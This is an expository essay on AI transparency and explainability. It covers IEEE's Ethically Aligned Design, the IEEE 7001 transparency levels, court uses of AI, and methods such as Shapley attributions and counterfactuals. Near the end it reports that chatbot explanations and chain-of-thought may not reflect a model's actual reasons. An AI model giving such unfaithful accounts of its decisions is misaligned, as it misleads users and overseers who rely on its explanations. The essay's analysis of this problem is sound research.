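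The word "always" is hard to reconcile with a sentence on the same page, absent from the 2016 draft, in which the committee grants that a task may "defy simple explanation" where a system performs it in a non-deterministic manner. Whether this is a contradiction depends on what counts as the basis of a decision. The basis could be a complete record of the inputs, the model version and the computation. A bank can keep such a record and an engineer can replay the decision from it, which is useful after an accident, but an applicant can't learn why the bank refused her from a list of a million multiplications. If the basis is instead a reason that a person can understand, nobody can honestly promise that it will always be discoverable, since some systems, like Günther and Kasirzadeh's image classifier, may have no such reason. The committee seems to have wanted both the record and the reason,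 because it counts explainability as part of transparency.

AI decisions can be hard to explain because they involve a very large number of quantities, most of which match no ordinary concept. Non-determinism is not the cause, since anyone can explain why a ticket won a random lottery. A credit-scoring network will typically return the same score every time it receives the same file, yet its developers may be unable to give a reason for that score. If a system does use random numbers, its makers can store them and repeat the run exactly.

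The Law chapter is more practical about explanations. IEEE's Law Committee points out that a useful explanation may not require anyone to look inside the system. In an example it takes from legal scholars, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells him he would have got the loan if he earned £45,000. This is the kind of practical reason Zerilli and colleagues asked for, unlike the "cognitive processes" they objected to in the 2017 draft. The committee also accepts that requiring explainability can limit a system's complexity and so reduce its performance. It suggests that the simpler of two approaches may be preferable when both work equally well in practice, but this does not help a bank whose opaque model predicts better than its readable one.

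### A rationale in place of a responsible person

Principle 6, "Accountability", requires AI systems to "provide an unambiguous rationale" for decisions. (The summaries of the principles say "all decisions", but the full text of this one omits "all".) A rationale is an explanation from the system, and the principle does not mention any person who must defend the decision or face consequences for it. Five of the other seven principles at least name creators or operators as the people with a duty.

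An unambiguous rationale may also be unfaithful, as when a refusal letter cites a short credit history but the actual cause was an old address. A faithful explanation is sometimes less tidy. If an applicant's debts and her income would each have been enough for a refusal, neither is the single reason, and a score built from hundreds of small contributions may have no main reason. A developer who took the principle literally might design a system to give one clear reason even when the decision doesn't have one.

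The recommendations under the principle deal more with people. IEEE's committee wants legislatures and courts to clarify responsibility and liability, if possible before anyone deploys a system. It wants creators, insurers, lawyers, users and others to develop norms together where none exist yet. It also recommends the register of AI systems. Its list of what to register has nine entries, from intended use to reward functions, but none is the name of a person or company. The committee presumably took the name for granted, since the stated purpose of the register is to show who is legally responsible. But an applicant could not use a register built from the list alone to find out whom to hold responsible.

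Even a complete register would only identify the responsible party. Principle 6 leaves the rest of human accountability to the courts and legislatures.

### Auditability and predictability

Ethically Aligned Design groups its principles under three "pillars" and places auditability under technical dependability. There it calls for new ways to validate and verify systems, which "could lead to better auditability" and to certification. On this wording, auditability is a hoped-for result of other work, and nobody has a duty to provide it.

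IEEE's Law Committee is firmer, at least about systems that courts and police use. It wants everyone who designs, buys, operates or tests such a system to keep records and take part in audits in good faith. It suggests that outside review boards could examine agencies that deal directly with the public, such as police departments. It also proposes a "public interest steward", who would see trade secrets and report conclusions without revealing the secrets. However, the audits it recommends are meant to establish who is responsible for an outcome. Testing whether a bank treats black and white applicants alike is a different aim and requires a criterion of equal treatment, which the committee declines to choose. It expects its principles to yield enough information for others to test a system against the definition of fairness they choose.

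Predictability is not among the eight principles, but in the Policy chapter IEEE's Policy Committee calls on governments to ensure that regulation addresses "transparency, explainability, predictability, and accountability", which omits only auditability from the usual five. The committee later treats reduced predictability as a problem lawmakers must deal with, because machine learning may make systems harder to predict and so complicate traditional liability rules.

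The Law Committee also discusses predictability when it considers whether an AI system could be a legal person, able to sue and be sued. The committee rejects this for now, partly because it could relieve designers and users of responsibility and so weaken their incentive to make systems safe. It adds that if people could one day control and predict AI systems easily and reliably, giving them legal personhood would be no more dangerous than giving it to corporations.

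These passages do not settle who should be able to predict what. The effectiveness principle gives people less than the ability to plan that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind. If tests show that a lending model makes mistakes in 3% of cases, a bank can expect about 30 mistakes in its next 1,000 decisions, provided the new applicants resemble those in the test. But an applicant can't tell from this whether her case will be one of them.

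### Four conditions for trusting AI in court

In the Law chapter, IEEE's Law Committee warns that courts and police may adopt AI without knowing whether it works, or may reject good systems out of blanket distrust and keep existing practices that suffer from human bias and error. The committee recommends "informed trust", based on evidence about the system and its operators. People trust surgeons and pilots with their lives because they know these professionals have met strict standards. The committee finds no equivalent standards for those who operate AI in the legal system, most of whom are allowed to use it without showing that they understand it.

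The committee sets four conditions for adopting a system:

- Effectiveness: sound evidence shows that the system is fit for its purpose.
- Competence: its creators specify the skills needed to operate it, and its operators meet those specifications.
- Accountability: everyone involved, from designers to testers, maintains clear lines of responsibility and is open to inquiry.
- Transparency: those with a stake in the results have access to the relevant information about how people built, tested and used the system.

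The committee's main example of success is software that searches emails and other files for evidence in lawsuits. Lawyers and courts hesitated to use it because they did not know whether it worked. From 2006, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government laboratory, ran trials and reported the results as two simple percentages, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, so finding 700 out of 1,000 gives a recall of 70%. Precision is the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant, so if one in three is irrelevant, precision is 67%. Some systems achieved about 80% on both. In a follow-up study, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that two automated systems did better than human reviewers. In 2012, a federal magistrate judge, Andrew Peck, approved the use of such software.

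The committee was not neutral about this history, since Grossman was a member and one of the co-chairs ran H5, the company behind one of the two winning systems. Still, the example shows that courts can come to trust software much as they trust a laboratory test, by learning how often it is wrong, without anyone having to explain why it set aside a particular email.

This approach works only when there is a right answer to compare with the system's output. For example, lawyers can read a sample of documents and decide which are relevant. For tools that predict reoffending, the committee notes that a court can see whether someone it released reoffends, but can hardly find out whether someone it kept in prison would have. There is no agreed measure of effectiveness for sentencing tools, and the committee urges great caution about relying on them.

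In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly on the basis of a "high risk" score from Compas, a commercial program whose code the defence could not examine. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis knew the program's inputs and output and had access to studies of its accuracy. The committee criticises the ruling because Loomis had to show that the program relied improperly on his gender without being able to find out how it used gender. Yet the court's reasoning resembles the committee's view that good evidence of effectiveness can build trust without disclosing trade secrets. The committee's criticism is stronger if it rests on the lack of any agreed measure of effectiveness for sentencing. Without such a measure, validation studies can't establish effectiveness the way the trials did for document searches.

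Evidence of effectiveness must also be shared with the people it is meant to convince. In a 2017 New York case, one side used software to select documents and then tested the selection. The judge read the test results in private and found them satisfactory, but the other side never saw them. The committee objects that people can gain confidence only by examining the figures and the method behind them, and that releasing them would have exposed no secrets.

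The committee illustrates competence with a 2018 test of Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 police booking photographs, and the service wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the similarity threshold at 80%, not the 99% that Amazon recommended for uses such as policing. The committee says that a police force using the lower setting would usually be guilty of incompetent use, but it also blames Amazon for not making its guidance prominent and clear.

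The Law chapter uses "accountability" in a sense much closer to the usual one than Principle 6 does. The committee complains that when someone asks who is accountable for an AI system's mistake, the answer is too often "It's hard to say", which in practice means no one or everyone. It recommends contracts that divide responsibility, an official in charge of an organisation's use of AI, and records of where each component came from. It also wants governments to ensure that people learn when AI played a role in a legal outcome that affects them and can appeal to a competent human being.

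The transparency condition is much less definite. The committee's table lists 15 kinds of information, such as the origin of the training data and the full model, and four groups who might receive it: operators, decision subjects, a public interest steward and the general public. Apart from one "not applicable", every cell contains a question mark. The committee calls the table a preliminary draft and prefers to leave the answers to each society and situation. That is a defensible choice for a worldwide document, but it means EAD does not tell a defendant what he is entitled to see.

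The committee also contradicts itself about how the four conditions fit together. It first describes them as "individually necessary and collectively sufficient", which would make each a minimum requirement. On the same page it writes that where a system has a well-established record of effectiveness, the other principles "may not be necessary to establish trust". The second statement suits document searches, where mistakes can often be corrected and both sides can test the results, but it suits sentencing badly. However well the tool performs on average, a defendant who suspects a mistake needs a reason for the decision, access to the evidence and someone with the power to correct the mistake.

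### Human error and human control

Under Principle 8, on competence, EAD says that algorithms may make better decisions than people, without the "error, inconsistency, and bias that can plague human decision-making". The asylum and sentencing studies support the claim about inconsistency. The claim about bias is too hopeful, since a model trained on biased decisions can repeat that bias, and EAD's Law Committee cites critics who warn that such tools may entrench inequality. The committee also observes that few precise measurements exist of how well humans perform the tasks AI now takes over. EAD therefore gives no general human benchmark that an AI system has to match.

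Under the same principle, the committee warns that as algorithmic decisions become more common, and so seem more natural, operators become less likely to question them and perhaps less able to. It wants creators to let humans override the system in appropriate circumstances, and operators to know when to do so. Knowing when to override is difficult. Suppose a system gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question in 10% of cases. Overruling it improves accuracy only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases the operator overrules, so the operator must find cases where errors are over five times as common as usual. An operator who overrules on a vague hunch will probably make the results worse.

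Ethically Aligned Design recommends under Principle 1, on human rights, that AI systems "always be subordinate to human judgment and control". If this means control over each decision, it would rule out automatic emergency braking in cars, which has to act before the driver can think. And an official who approves hundreds of outputs a day may formally control each one without exercising any judgment. The recommendation is more plausible if it means that people should decide where to use a system, set its limits and keep the power to withdraw it.

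Ethically Aligned Design calls on governments and industry, in both its executive summary and its Law chapter, to identify decisions that nobody should ever delegate to AI, but neither passage gives an example. The decision to kill in war is a likely candidate, but the chapter on autonomous weapons is missing from the first edition because its committee did not finish in time. The chapters on extended reality and on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are missing for the same reason.

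### Global Initiative 2.0

Safety is much more prominent in the programme's current phase, Global Initiative 2.0, which its executive committee agreed on in 2023 and IEEE has since renewed. Its planned report, "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", is meant to move AI governance from reducing risks to building safety into systems from the start, including generative AI models. IEEE's published plans also include exploring a new family of standards for generative AI and large language models, writing toolkits for particular industries and parts of government, and forming a community of "AI Safety Champions". The programme's description does not mention transparency, explainability, predictability, auditability or accountability by name. The closest link to them is a campaign to promote the IEEE 7000 series, which includes the transparency standard that grew out of Principle 5.

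## How transparency is specified and tested

IEEE 7001, the standard that grew out of Ethically Aligned Design's transparency principle, sets specific requirements that assessors can check. According to IEEE (2022), the project began in December 2016 and the standard came out in March 2022. IEEE states the standard's purpose using the treatise's most ambitious word, "always": it "should always be possible to understand why and how the system behaved" as it did. However, the requirements come in degrees, and a maker can meet some of them without meeting the rest.

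The standard covers robots and pure software, including systems that learn from data. One of its examples of harm is a person being denied a loan because a credit-scoring system made a mistake. The standard specifies what a system must have to reach each level of transparency and lets the maker decide how to provide it.

### What counts as transparent

IEEE 7001 treats transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular recipient. Under the definition in Winfield and colleagues' paper on the draft standard, the information must be honest, in a form the recipient can use, and relevant to the causes of what the system did. A bank's statement about its commitment to fair lending may be true, but it doesn't explain why the bank turned down a particular applicant.

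True information can also mislead, so the definition in a later draft (reproduced in *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) warns against statements that are technically true but framed so that people misunderstand them. Even this definition leaves room for abuse. A software engineer interviewed for that paper imagined a malicious colleague who has three or four genuine reasons for refusing a loan and reports whichever one will cause the most offence.

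The drafters disagreed about how far to go with explainability, which the standard treats as the part of transparency that non-experts can use. An explanation is easier for most people to read than a raw log, but it is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors and bias. The standard specifies both, for different systems and different people.

### Five groups with different needs

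Users need to know what the system is doing and why, so that they can judge how far to rely on it. Ethically Aligned Design did not make clear which group a refused mortgage applicant belonged to. The standard's credit-scoring example, which Schor and colleagues reprint, treats loan applicants as users who deserve a chance to understand their assessment and to seek redress if it is wrong or unfair.

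For the public and bystanders, who did not choose the systems around them, the lowest level of transparency requires a system to make clear that it is a machine. Higher levels add warnings about the data the system collects.

Safety certifiers need evidence that a system meets its specification (verification) and suits its purpose (validation). At the lowest level of transparency, documents are enough. Higher levels may require the source code, the test materials and details of the training data, so that certifiers can repeat the checks themselves.

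Accident investigators need a record of what happened. Lawyers and expert witnesses use everything the other groups receive, as well as evidence about the company, such as certified quality management or an ethical risk assessment.

### Levels that are present or absent

Each group has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the maximum achievable. Transparency has no natural unit, so the drafters described a feature for each level, and the assessor decides only whether that feature is demonstrably present. The drafters settled on five levels as a compromise between drawing fine distinctions and keeping the levels easy for an assessor to tell apart. The table gives the levels for robots in the abbreviated wording of Winfield and colleagues' paper.

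| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that can record and play back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs (such as movements), with dates and times |
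| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the last action in speech or text | As level 2, in line with an open or industry standard, and with high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | As level 4, with tools from the designers for visualising the log |

Unlike the investigators' levels, the users' levels do not build on one another. A robot could have a "why" function and no manual, so an assessment has to list every user level the robot reaches, not just the highest. The later draft also fills in level 5 for users, as a continuous explanation that adapts to the person's needs and situation.

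For investigators, the important step is from level 3 to level 4. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars whose simple recorders could show investigators what went wrong but not why. A record of the decision to brake late is useful, but an engineer trying to prevent the next crash also needs to know how the car classified the obstacle.

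The drafters set level 1 at what people could expect of a well-designed system in 2021 and made the higher levels more demanding, with some depending on unfinished research. A standard based only on existing practice would have let most careful makers pass without changing anything, but going beyond it meant that some requirements were guesses about the future. Winfield and colleagues say that levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics, yet the later draft describes every level as technically feasible and each as typically harder to achieve than the last.

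In Schor and colleagues' survey, designers' ratings of difficulty did not follow the order of the levels. Of 32 respondents, 16 thought the interactive material of level 2 would be difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for the "why" function and 12 of 31 for level 4. The sample is small, and respondents were rating descriptions rather than things they had built. Still, a higher level is weak evidence that a maker has tried harder.

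Language models have since made levels 3 and 4 easy to imitate, because a chatbot will readily answer "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if?" In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for visitors to a city and then to explain its recommendations. They expected poor explanations, but it did quite well across many types of question. However, they found no information on what, if anything, OpenAI had done to make its answers match the actual reasons, and concluded that nobody could rely on the explanations.

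Their scoresheet therefore includes questions about how reliable the explanations are and what makes them reliable. Winikoff and colleagues note that IEEE's worked example of a medical diagnosis system has no such question. The example requires a "why" function and a "what if" function, but no way to tell whether the answers are true. The standard's definition ought to cover this, because an invented reason is neither honest nor relevant to the cause. However, an assessor who checks only that the function exists will still give the chatbot its transparency level.

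### From required levels to a gap

The standard has two procedures, specification, which sets the transparency levels a planned system should reach, and assessment, which records the levels an existing system has reached. Winfield and colleagues illustrate specification with nextVac, a fictional maker of domestic robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals and care homes.

The company begins by visiting such places and talking to staff and cleaning contractors. It then sets a level for each group and writes down its reasons, including why it does not need the higher ones. The design then goes through an ethical risk assessment under BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. The company repeats the process until the product is feasible and deals with the risks.

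| Group | Required level | What nextVac must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A full manual and an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | 2 | Lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, visible cues to its sensors, and public information about the data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of the system and its validation, and a simulation of the robot |
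| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails |

NextVac leaves out the "why" function because the cleaner has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can signal. It stops at level 3 for investigators partly because the robot does not learn. A lender whose model retrains on new cases could not give that reason.

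Winfield and colleagues do not assess a finished cleaner, but comparing one with the table would be simple. If a prototype had everything in the table except that its log contained only sensor readings, commands and movements, it would be at level 2 for investigators instead of the required level 3. The engineers could find what to add in the description of level 3. Giving users a "why" function instead would not raise the investigators' level, because the groups' levels are independent and an investigator can't reconstruct a collision from a feature meant for nurses.

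The paper assesses RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot for a voice, as an example. An earlier risk assessment had found that the toy kept no log, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate, so the example assumes that the makers have added one. RoboTED reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 2 for each of the three expert groups, and level 1 for the public, because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes. It earns the user levels by providing an online guide and a manual, whether or not parents read them. The manual warns parents that a child may become addicted to the toy or come to believe that it cares for them.

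The standard also requires very little for compliance, since a system only has to reach level 1 for a single group. A credit-scoring company could give its test documents to a certifier, tell applicants nothing and still comply. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that calling a system "compliant" would mislead, and want makers to report the levels for every group. The levels a system should reach depend on its risks, which the standard leaves to others to judge. Anyone who wants transparency as a minimum requirement can use the scale from IEEE 7001 but has to decide separately which level is the minimum.

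### What designers made of it

There seems to be no published assessment of a language model against IEEE 7001, and little sign that companies use the standard on other products. The best evidence of how it might work in practice is Schor and colleagues' study, which surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021, shortly before the standard was published. Eighteen of the 22 used no standards for the parts of a system that users see. Each interviewee considered one of the first three transparency levels for users in one of two examples from the standard, credit scoring or video moderation. Only four found the level appropriate, half found it appropriate under certain conditions, and the rest did not find it appropriate.

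The credit example did worse, and everyone who discussed it found the level incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the situation. A product manager in finance said that an applicant needs to know what to do next and how to improve her score, and that otherwise the company is just justifying itself. This is a good objection to levels 1 to 3, which describe the system and its last decision, but a weaker one to level 4, where a "what if" function could tell the applicant whether paying off her car loan would change the answer. IEEE's credit example recommends only the first three levels for applicants, so the interviewees never discussed level 4, which might have satisfied them.

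Other complaints were about vagueness. One engineer said he could not tell whether a system provided "accessible information" because the level did not specify who the users were or what they needed to know. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a standard meant for both vacuum cleaners and credit scores. The drafters hoped that others would write more precise versions for particular fields, with numbers such as 7001.1. The study is also limited because most participants worked in France or elsewhere in Europe, many came through the lead author's networks, and several struggled with the English terms.

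IEEE still lists its 2021 standard as active, with no amendments or corrections, and shows no current projects for the group that wrote it. Under IEEE's rules, a standard becomes inactive if nobody revises it within ten years, so this one has until about the end of 2031. ISO/IEC (2025) has published a taxonomy of what organisations can disclose about an AI system, its model and its social setting. In April 2026, a separate IEEE working group approved a first draft of a method for scoring trustworthiness, with transparency as one of several properties.

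### Public registers and published scores

Much disclosure happens without an assessor. Some governments publish registers of the algorithms their offices use, so that a person who has lost a benefit can look up whether software played a part and what it was for. Britain's Central Digital and Data Office published an Algorithmic Transparency Standard for this purpose in November 2021, a few months before IEEE 7001. The Netherlands also has a national register.

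The number of entries in a register is a poor measure of openness. An office that describes ten harmless chatbots but omits its fraud-scoring system will look more open than an office that publishes a single, thorough entry on fraud scoring. Finding the missing entries requires an independent list of the software in use, for instance from purchasing records. Even a complete register describes tools only in general, so a benefits claimant can learn from it that a system exists but not why it flagged her.

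*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), from Stanford University, is the best-known measure of transparency for the large models behind chatbots. It checks what a developer discloses about its flagship model against 100 indicators, starting with the resources used to build it. Desmond reported in *AI Transparency Elusive, Opaque; Needs Defining* that Meta came first in the first edition with 54 points, followed by Hugging Face with 53 and OpenAI with 48. Amazon came last with 12.

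The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports that it then fell by 17 points in 2025, to just above its 2023 level. Developers still disclose especially little about training data and its copyright status, and many do not disclose the size of their models. Changes in the set of companies or stricter indicators can explain part of any change in the average, but a fall this large does not support the idea that developers become steadily more open as their products spread.

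A German assessment asked similar questions on behalf of public offices that might adopt a model. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) explains that its 21 questions come from the documentation form in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The assessment used only what developers had published on their websites, in technical papers or in model cards (short documents about a model's data, performance and limits). *MÖVE* (2026) reports that 39 models from 13 providers scored an average of 26.9 out of 42 points, with a range of 18 to 38. The larger version of Apertus, a Swiss model developed with European law in mind from the start, scored highest, which suggests that developers can disclose much of this information if they plan for it.

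These scores count published answers, which helps a ministry choose between suppliers, but they are a much weaker measure of whether the answers are good. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often lacking.

### Seeing and understanding

In their 2018 paper "Seeing without knowing", Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that people can look inside a system without understanding it, and that openness does not necessarily give anyone power over those who run it. Smith and colleagues draw on the paper to argue that a company can overwhelm people with documents that seem transparent but that only experts can follow.

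Smith and colleagues' own survey suggests that something like this has happened with generative AI, even if nobody intended it. They asked 250 ordinary users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 people who work on AI policy to rate the importance of 13 kinds of transparency, such as source citations and independent audits, and to say whether the tool they used offered each one. All three groups cared about much the same things. To measure the gap between importance and availability, the researchers put importance on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage who said the feature was available. The average gap was about 35 points for users and under 20 for builders. Only 29% of users had heard of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a whole AI product and its risks, compared with 73% of builders.

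One weakness of the method is that Smith and colleagues left out everyone who answered "don't know", which for independent audits was 121 people. The availability figures also don't distinguish features that do not exist from features that people never found. This matters less than it seems under IEEE 7001, which defines transparency as a transfer of information, so a document that never reaches the user does not provide transparency to her.

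The largest gap for users, at 55 points, was in knowing how confident the system is in its answer. Language models already produce some of the information needed, since they assign a probability to each piece of text they might generate next. But *LLM-FACETS* (2026) points out that no standard web interface displays these probabilities in a form that non-technical people can use. Displaying them would not fully solve the problem, because a model can assign a high probability to the next word of a false sentence.

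What people want to know also depends on the task. When the survey moved from an everyday question to one about health, the share of users who chose information about the system's limits as one of their top three features rose from 12% to 44%. *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, mentions a reported case in which a man followed a chatbot's advice to replace table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital. A clear warning against relying on the chatbot for medical advice might have helped him more than an account of its training data. Builders also mean different things by transparency. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of people who build systems from several cooperating language models, some took it to mean telling users what the system can't do, while others wanted step-by-step records of the messages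 passed between models.

One answer to the objection is to test comprehension directly. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) reserves its highest transparency level for systems whose makers have run tests with end users. A bank could give its explanation to one group and not to another, then ask both which of several new applications the bank would approve. If the first group does no better, they have learned nothing from the explanation about the bank's decisions, even if they say it was clear. Asking people whether they feel informed would not be enough, because explanations can make them overconfident, a danger that Winfield and colleagues also acknowledge. Comprehension tests cost more than checking that a manual exists, and the result depends on who takes part. Simple levels therefore still make sense for simple products, but a mortgage lender's explanation letter should be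 tested.

Disclosure can also help when few people understand it. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, quotes an officer of a lender who argued that having to give reasons makes developers ask themselves, "Are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" A bank that would be embarrassed to say it relies on old addresses may remove them from its model before any applicant asks. The effect depends on outsiders being able to notice and object. O'Shaughnessy warns that when developers produce the information, judge it and decide what to do about it, there is no outside body to force a change.

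### Gaming and trade secrets

A common argument against disclosure is that people will use it to cheat. One of Schor and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that some customers will lie if an insurer announces what it looks for, whereas a creator can respond to a similar announcement from a video site by making a different video, which is presumably what the site wants.

The same distinction applies to loans. An applicant who learns that her debts count against her may pay some off, which makes her a safer borrower, and the bank can check that she has done so. Disclosure causes trouble when a factor merely correlates with repayment, such as the hour at which someone applies. Once applicants know about it, they will all apply at the favoured hour and the factor will stop predicting repayment. A bank that fears this has a reason to keep the factor secret, but also a reason to question whether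 it should refuse anyone a home loan on that basis.

The argument is much stronger for fraud detection, where the people most eager to read the rules are those trying to commit fraud. IEEE 7001 helps here because it has separate scales for different audiences. An office can give certifiers and investigators the full detail while telling claimants only that it checks for fraud, what kinds of data it uses and how to contest a mistake.

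Separate scales also resolve much of the concern about trade secrets. O'Shaughnessy notes that explanations can expose proprietary details, but an applicant rarely needs the source code, and a certifier can examine it in confidence. The applicant then has to trust the certifier, which is a real drawback if the certifier depends on the company for its fees. Requiring that trust may be too much for some public uses. Idaho, for example, has passed a law requiring openness about the models and data behind software that assesses defendants before trial.

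Companies also withhold information for reasons other than protecting ordinary trade secrets. Smith and colleagues list exposure to copyright claims among the reasons for withholding details about models. A developer that hides its training data for this reason is protecting itself from the people with the best claim to know what the data contains. Privacy is a better reason to withhold information. If RoboTED could explain everything it did, some explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

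## How explanations of a decision are produced and checked

An assessor using IEEE 7001 can confirm that a system answers "why did you do that?" without learning whether its answers are true. Checking them requires knowing how they were produced. A lender that wants to give reasons for a decision has four main options. It can use a model simple enough for a person to read, attribute part of the result to each fact in the application, find the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision, or have a language model generate an explanation of its own decision.

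An invented lender shows how these work. It uses the formula

Score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant with an income of 45 and debts of 15 scores 90 − 45 = 45, so the lender refuses her.

### Models simple enough to read

This lender can show the applicant the formula. Nothing else affected her score, so the explanation is complete and certain to be faithful. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 paper that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models like this one, and that explaining an opaque model is a poor substitute.

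Explanations added to an opaque model often come from a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin pointed out that a lender with a perfect imitation would not need the opaque model at all. If the simpler model matches the opaque one in only 90% of cases, one loan applicant in ten gets reasons that do not fit the decision and has no way to tell.

A readable model can be a list of rules instead of a formula. Rudin and her colleagues built one with three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as Compas, the commercial program whose score contributed to Eric Loomis's sentence. A young man who reads the list can see that it counts his sex against him, and can object.

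Models become harder to read as they grow. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) note in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* that even a decision tree becomes hard to interpret once it has too many branches, and nobody can take in a formula with 300 terms. Even with a short formula, the applicant cannot see which of her two figures counted more against her, or what she should do about it.

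### Dividing the result among the inputs

Attribution methods give each input a share of the result, measured against a baseline, commonly an average applicant. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 50, owes 10 and scores 70, and the refused applicant scores 25 points less. Her income is 5 lower, so its share is 2 × −5 = −10 points, and her debts are 5 higher, so their share is −3 × 5 = −15. O'Shaughnessy describes a sample method in American credit rules that works much like this, in which the lender names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. This applicant's refusal letter would list debt first.

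An opaque model has no weights to read off, so an analyst has to swap inputs and watch the score. A popular way of doing this comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. With inputs in place of players, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group. There are n inputs, and |S| of them are in the group. v(S) is the score of an imaginary applicant who has the refused applicant's values for the inputs in S and average values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in score when input i joins the group. The first bracket is a weight that makes the sum an average over every order in which the inputs could join.

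The refused applicant's income and debts can be switched in only two orders. Starting from the average applicant's 70 points, switching to her real income gives 60, and then switching to her real debts gives 45. If her debts are switched first, the score goes from 70 to 55, and then her income takes it to 45. Her income lowers the score by 10 points and her debts lower it by 15 in both orders, so averaging over the orders changes nothing.

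The order in which inputs are added matters when they interact. Suppose the lender also deducts 10 points from anyone who both earns less than 50 and owes more than 12. The applicant's score drops to 35. Income now lowers her score by 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, an average of 15. Debt lowers it by 15 or 25, an average of 20. These two shares add up to the 35 points between her score and the average applicant's. The number of possible groups of inputs doubles with each extra input, and twenty inputs make more than a million, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of groups.

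Other attribution methods divide the same score differently, even when every calculation is correct. One method resets one input at a time to its average and records how much the score recovers. For the lender with the extra deduction, it attributes 20 points to income and 25 to debt, a total of 45 for a gap of 35. Another multiplies each input by its weight, which amounts to comparing the applicant with somebody who has no income and no debts. Under the original formula, this gives +90 for income and −45 for debt, so her income now counts in her favour.

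According to the research that O'Shaughnessy reviews, data scientists typically run several explanation methods and have no reliable way to choose between them when the results conflict. They tend to prefer methods that seem more consistent, more recent or better grounded in theory, or that agree with their intuition. Choosing by intuition is the most worrying habit, because an analyst who expects debt to matter will keep whichever method attributes the decision to debt. A lender can guard against this by choosing the method and the comparison group before looking at any applications.

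### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have led to a different decision. With debts of 15, the applicant would have needed an income of 52.5, since 105 − 45 = 60. With her income of 45, she would have needed debts of 10, since 90 − 30 = 60. An income of 48 with debts of 12 would also have been enough. Which change is smallest depends on how the lender compares £1,000 more income with £1,000 less debt. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in 2017, and *Ethically Aligned Design* took its £45,000 income example from them.

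The attribution shows why the applicant scored lower than an average person, while the counterfactual shows what would have got her the loan. If the lender lowered its pass mark to 40, it would approve her, but her attributions would still be −10 and −15. If it compared her with its existing customers, who might earn 55 and owe 14 on average, income would account for −20 and debt for only −3. The main reason for her low score would change from debt to income, but both counterfactuals would stay the same. Attributions can also be a poor guide to what to change. An applicant who reads that her income lowered her score by 10 points might raise her income to the average of 50, but she would then score 55 and be refused again.

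A counterfactual is easy to check, because anyone with access to the system can change the debt to 10 and run the file again. However, it may be useless to the applicant if it depends on her age, or out of date if the lender retrains the model while she is paying off her debts. A true counterfactual can also leave out what matters most. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage case, a bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have been enough, without mentioning that a different previous address would have been enough too. Anyone who chooses the method, the comparison group or the counterfactual can use that choice to mislead on purpose.

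### What language models write about their own answers

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions. Many also write out their working before they answer, called a chain of thought. This often improves the answers, and it looks like a record of how the model reached them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used the technique and estimated that 244 treated it as a way of interpreting the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 treated it this way.

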